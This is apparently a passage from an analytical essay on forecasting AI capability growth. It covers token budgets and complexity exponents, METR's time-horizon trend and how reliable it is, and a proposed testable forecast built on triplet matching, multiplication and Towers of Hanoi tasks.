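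If the constant c is wrong by a factor of f, the date moves by d × log2 f months, whatever the value of k. Using 85 tokens per item instead of ten would delay every date for the list by about 22 months. The error would be much larger if the constant came from a theorem. With a six-bit summary, the BAPO bound for majority guarantees only one token per 16,384 bits, so using that instead of ten tokens per bit would make the forecast about ten years too early. Errors in k matter more the further ahead one forecasts. If the true k for the list were 1.2, the hundredfold increase would take nine months longer than predicted.

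Besides the budget, generation speed and usable context length limit the chain, so each needs its own trend line, measured on the models in question. If the customer wants an answer within ten minutes and the model writes 100 tokens per second, the chain can have at most 60,000 tokens, enough for 6,000 items. The budget covers a chain of that length after 34 months, and further price cuts then have no effect unless generation also gets faster. A context window of a million tokens can hold a list of at most about 91,000 items together with its chain.

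The longest sequence of dependent steps sets the minimum wall-clock time, so its growth rate is the relevant one for speed. Predicting one cell of Rule 110 after n updates takes about n² operations but only n dependent rounds. Doubling the speed of each round doubles the n that fits within a deadline, while doubling the budget raises n by only 41%. The forecasting rule also doesn't cover answers given in a single forward pass, where money helps only if developers spend it on deeper models.

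### What METR's time horizons show

Most dated forecasts of AI capability start from an observed trend in performance. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then fits a curve for each AI agent that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the agent spends on them, since an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

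METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI R&D-relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

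The horizon's doubling time depends on the year from which the trend is measured. The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, counting from 12 hours in February 2026.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

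The middle date moves to the summer of 2026 if the true starting point was 66 hours, and to November 2027 if it was 5.3 hours. The date also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year in much the same way, and presents the resulting dates as extrapolations that are valid only if the trend continues.

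METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days is close to the seven months for the list task, but the similarity means little because METR checks that each model had enough tokens, so the horizon doesn't measure what a model can do with a fixed budget. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) instead explains the horizon's growth by how errors accumulate. The length a model can handle is inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If that rate falls as C^(−a), where C is computing power, and C doubles every d months, then the horizon doubles every d/a months. This has the same form as the budget rule, with 1/a in place of k, but the limit is reliability.

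Analysts disagree about whether an agent's cost per hour of human work replaced rises as its horizon gets longer. Dividing the budget an agent needs to reach its full horizon by the length of that horizon suggests that hourly costs have been rising, but the result is inflated because the budget also covers tasks much longer than the horizon. The cost of successful runs near the horizon suggests that agents have steadily cost about 3% of what a person would, though they may succeed mainly on cheap tasks.

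### Comparison with forecasts from trends

A trend in performance already includes the effects of better algorithms, better training and larger budgets, which a forecast based on growth exponents has to add separately. But a single trend line gives no reason to expect some tasks to improve much more slowly than others, as the Towers of Hanoi does in the table of three tasks.

Trend forecasts can also miss. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative. The rule based on n and k would not have helped, because nobody has a value for either in a typical software task.

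The same is true of larger milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They had shortened their timelines after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Expressivity results neither support nor contradict that date, because AI research isn't a family of problems with a known growth rate. They apply at most to parts of the job, such as following the state of a long program without running it.

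### Is human time a measure of problem size?

If human working time were a good proxy for problem size or serial depth, we could use METR's trend directly to estimate when AI will reach the sizes or depths described in the theorems. METR chooses tasks with serial length in mind. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them at once. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals the next problem.

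The time a task takes humans also predicts AI success fairly well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that human time strongly predicts how hard a task is for AI. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the relation in reverse, estimating a task's difficulty from AI models' performance and converting it into human time. Growth rates seem robust too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, using a different set of machine-learning tasks, found a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

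But the absolute values are much less stable. On WeirdML, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

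Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In other domains, the time a task takes people can be nearly unrelated to whether AI succeeds at it. They cite work by METR on video understanding and by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

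Repeated attempts at the same tasks are further evidence against treating human time as a count of steps. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of error, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them, so something other than length must decide most of these outcomes.

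Human time also measures total effort, whereas serial depth depends on which steps must wait for earlier ones. A person might need about as long to add up 1,000 numbers as to follow 1,000 swaps of five cups, but shallow circuits exist for the addition and probably don't for tracking the cups. Human time therefore seems usable for tracking average progress on similar tasks, but a poor substitute for n in a theorem. Researchers could test this by recording human time and the longest chain of dependent steps for the same tasks, then comparing how well each predicts failure.

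### What can overturn a dated forecast

A better algorithm can lower k. A chain that multiplies two n-digit numbers by the Fourier method needs about n log n steps instead of n². At the same budget trend, going from 100 digits to 1,000 would take 27 months instead of 47, if a model learned the method and its overhead were small. Many algorithmic breakthroughs change forecasts far less. For example, lowering the exponent for all-pairs shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995 would allow a tenfold increase in network size only about eight hours sooner.

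A tool call can move all the serial work out of the model. The 36-year forecast for the Towers of Hanoi would be wrong as soon as the customer let the model run code. A forecast therefore has to specify which tools the model may use.

Other improvements leave k unchanged and lower the constant. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes a comparison by Epoch AI on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. On the seven-month trend, a saving that large would have taken almost 22 months. The saving in money may have been different because the two models have different prices per token.

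A forecaster who follows only the trend in pretraining loss could miss a saving of this kind. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The loss would therefore stay the same if reinforcement learning taught a model to reason in fewer tokens.

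The rule can also include steady algorithmic progress. If the same money buys twice as many tokens every d months, and the tokens needed per step halve every h months, the effective doubling time is 1/(1/d + 1/h) months, or three and a half months when d and h are both seven. This calculation can count the same progress twice, because Epoch AI's price trend compares models of equal performance and so already includes smaller models catching up with larger ones.

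### A forecast that could be scored

The three tasks from the earlier table can be turned into a test. The budget would be the lowest price at which any public model in January 2027 solves at least 80% of triplet-matching problems with 200 numbers. Testers would then find the largest size of each task that any model could solve on that budget with the same accuracy, and repeat the search two years later.

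| Part of the forecast | Statement |
|---|---|
| Task families | Triplet matching; multiplication with every single-digit product written out; the Towers of Hanoi with every move listed |
| Conditions | One chain of thought per answer, no tools, newly generated problems |
| Size range | 200 to about 5,600 numbers; roughly 14 to 75 digits; roughly 7 to 12 disks |
| Budget | The same number of dollars per answer in January 2027 and January 2029 |
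| Predicted exponents | Cost grows as n, n² and 2ⁿ |
| Predicted growth | The list grows by a factor g between 5 and 28, the number of digits by √g, and the number of disks by log2 g |
| Result that refutes the budget trend | g falls outside 5 to 28 |
| Result that refutes the exponents | The number of digits grows by less than g^0.35 or more than g^0.7, or the number of disks differs from the prediction by more than two |

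The range for g allows a doubling time of five to ten months. The second test is largely independent of that guess because it compares the tasks with one another. If the list grows 16-fold, the number of digits should grow fourfold and the puzzle should gain four disks, whether lower prices or better models caused the improvement. This comparison works only if the improvement affects all three tasks about equally.

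Accumulated errors could also stop the models before they use up the budget. An 80% success rate with 11 disks allows about one uncorrected error per 9,200 moves, close to the error rate implied by GPT-5's results on adding numbers. Testers should therefore record whether each failure came from a wrong move or from running out of budget.

Researchers could test the exponents before 2029 by giving one model triplet-matching problems with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 numbers and plotting the tokens it uses against problem size on logarithmic scales. The predicted slope is between 0.9 and 1.2. A slope below 0.8, with accuracy still above 95%, would be evidence against the assumption that trained models need chains as long as the restricted models do.
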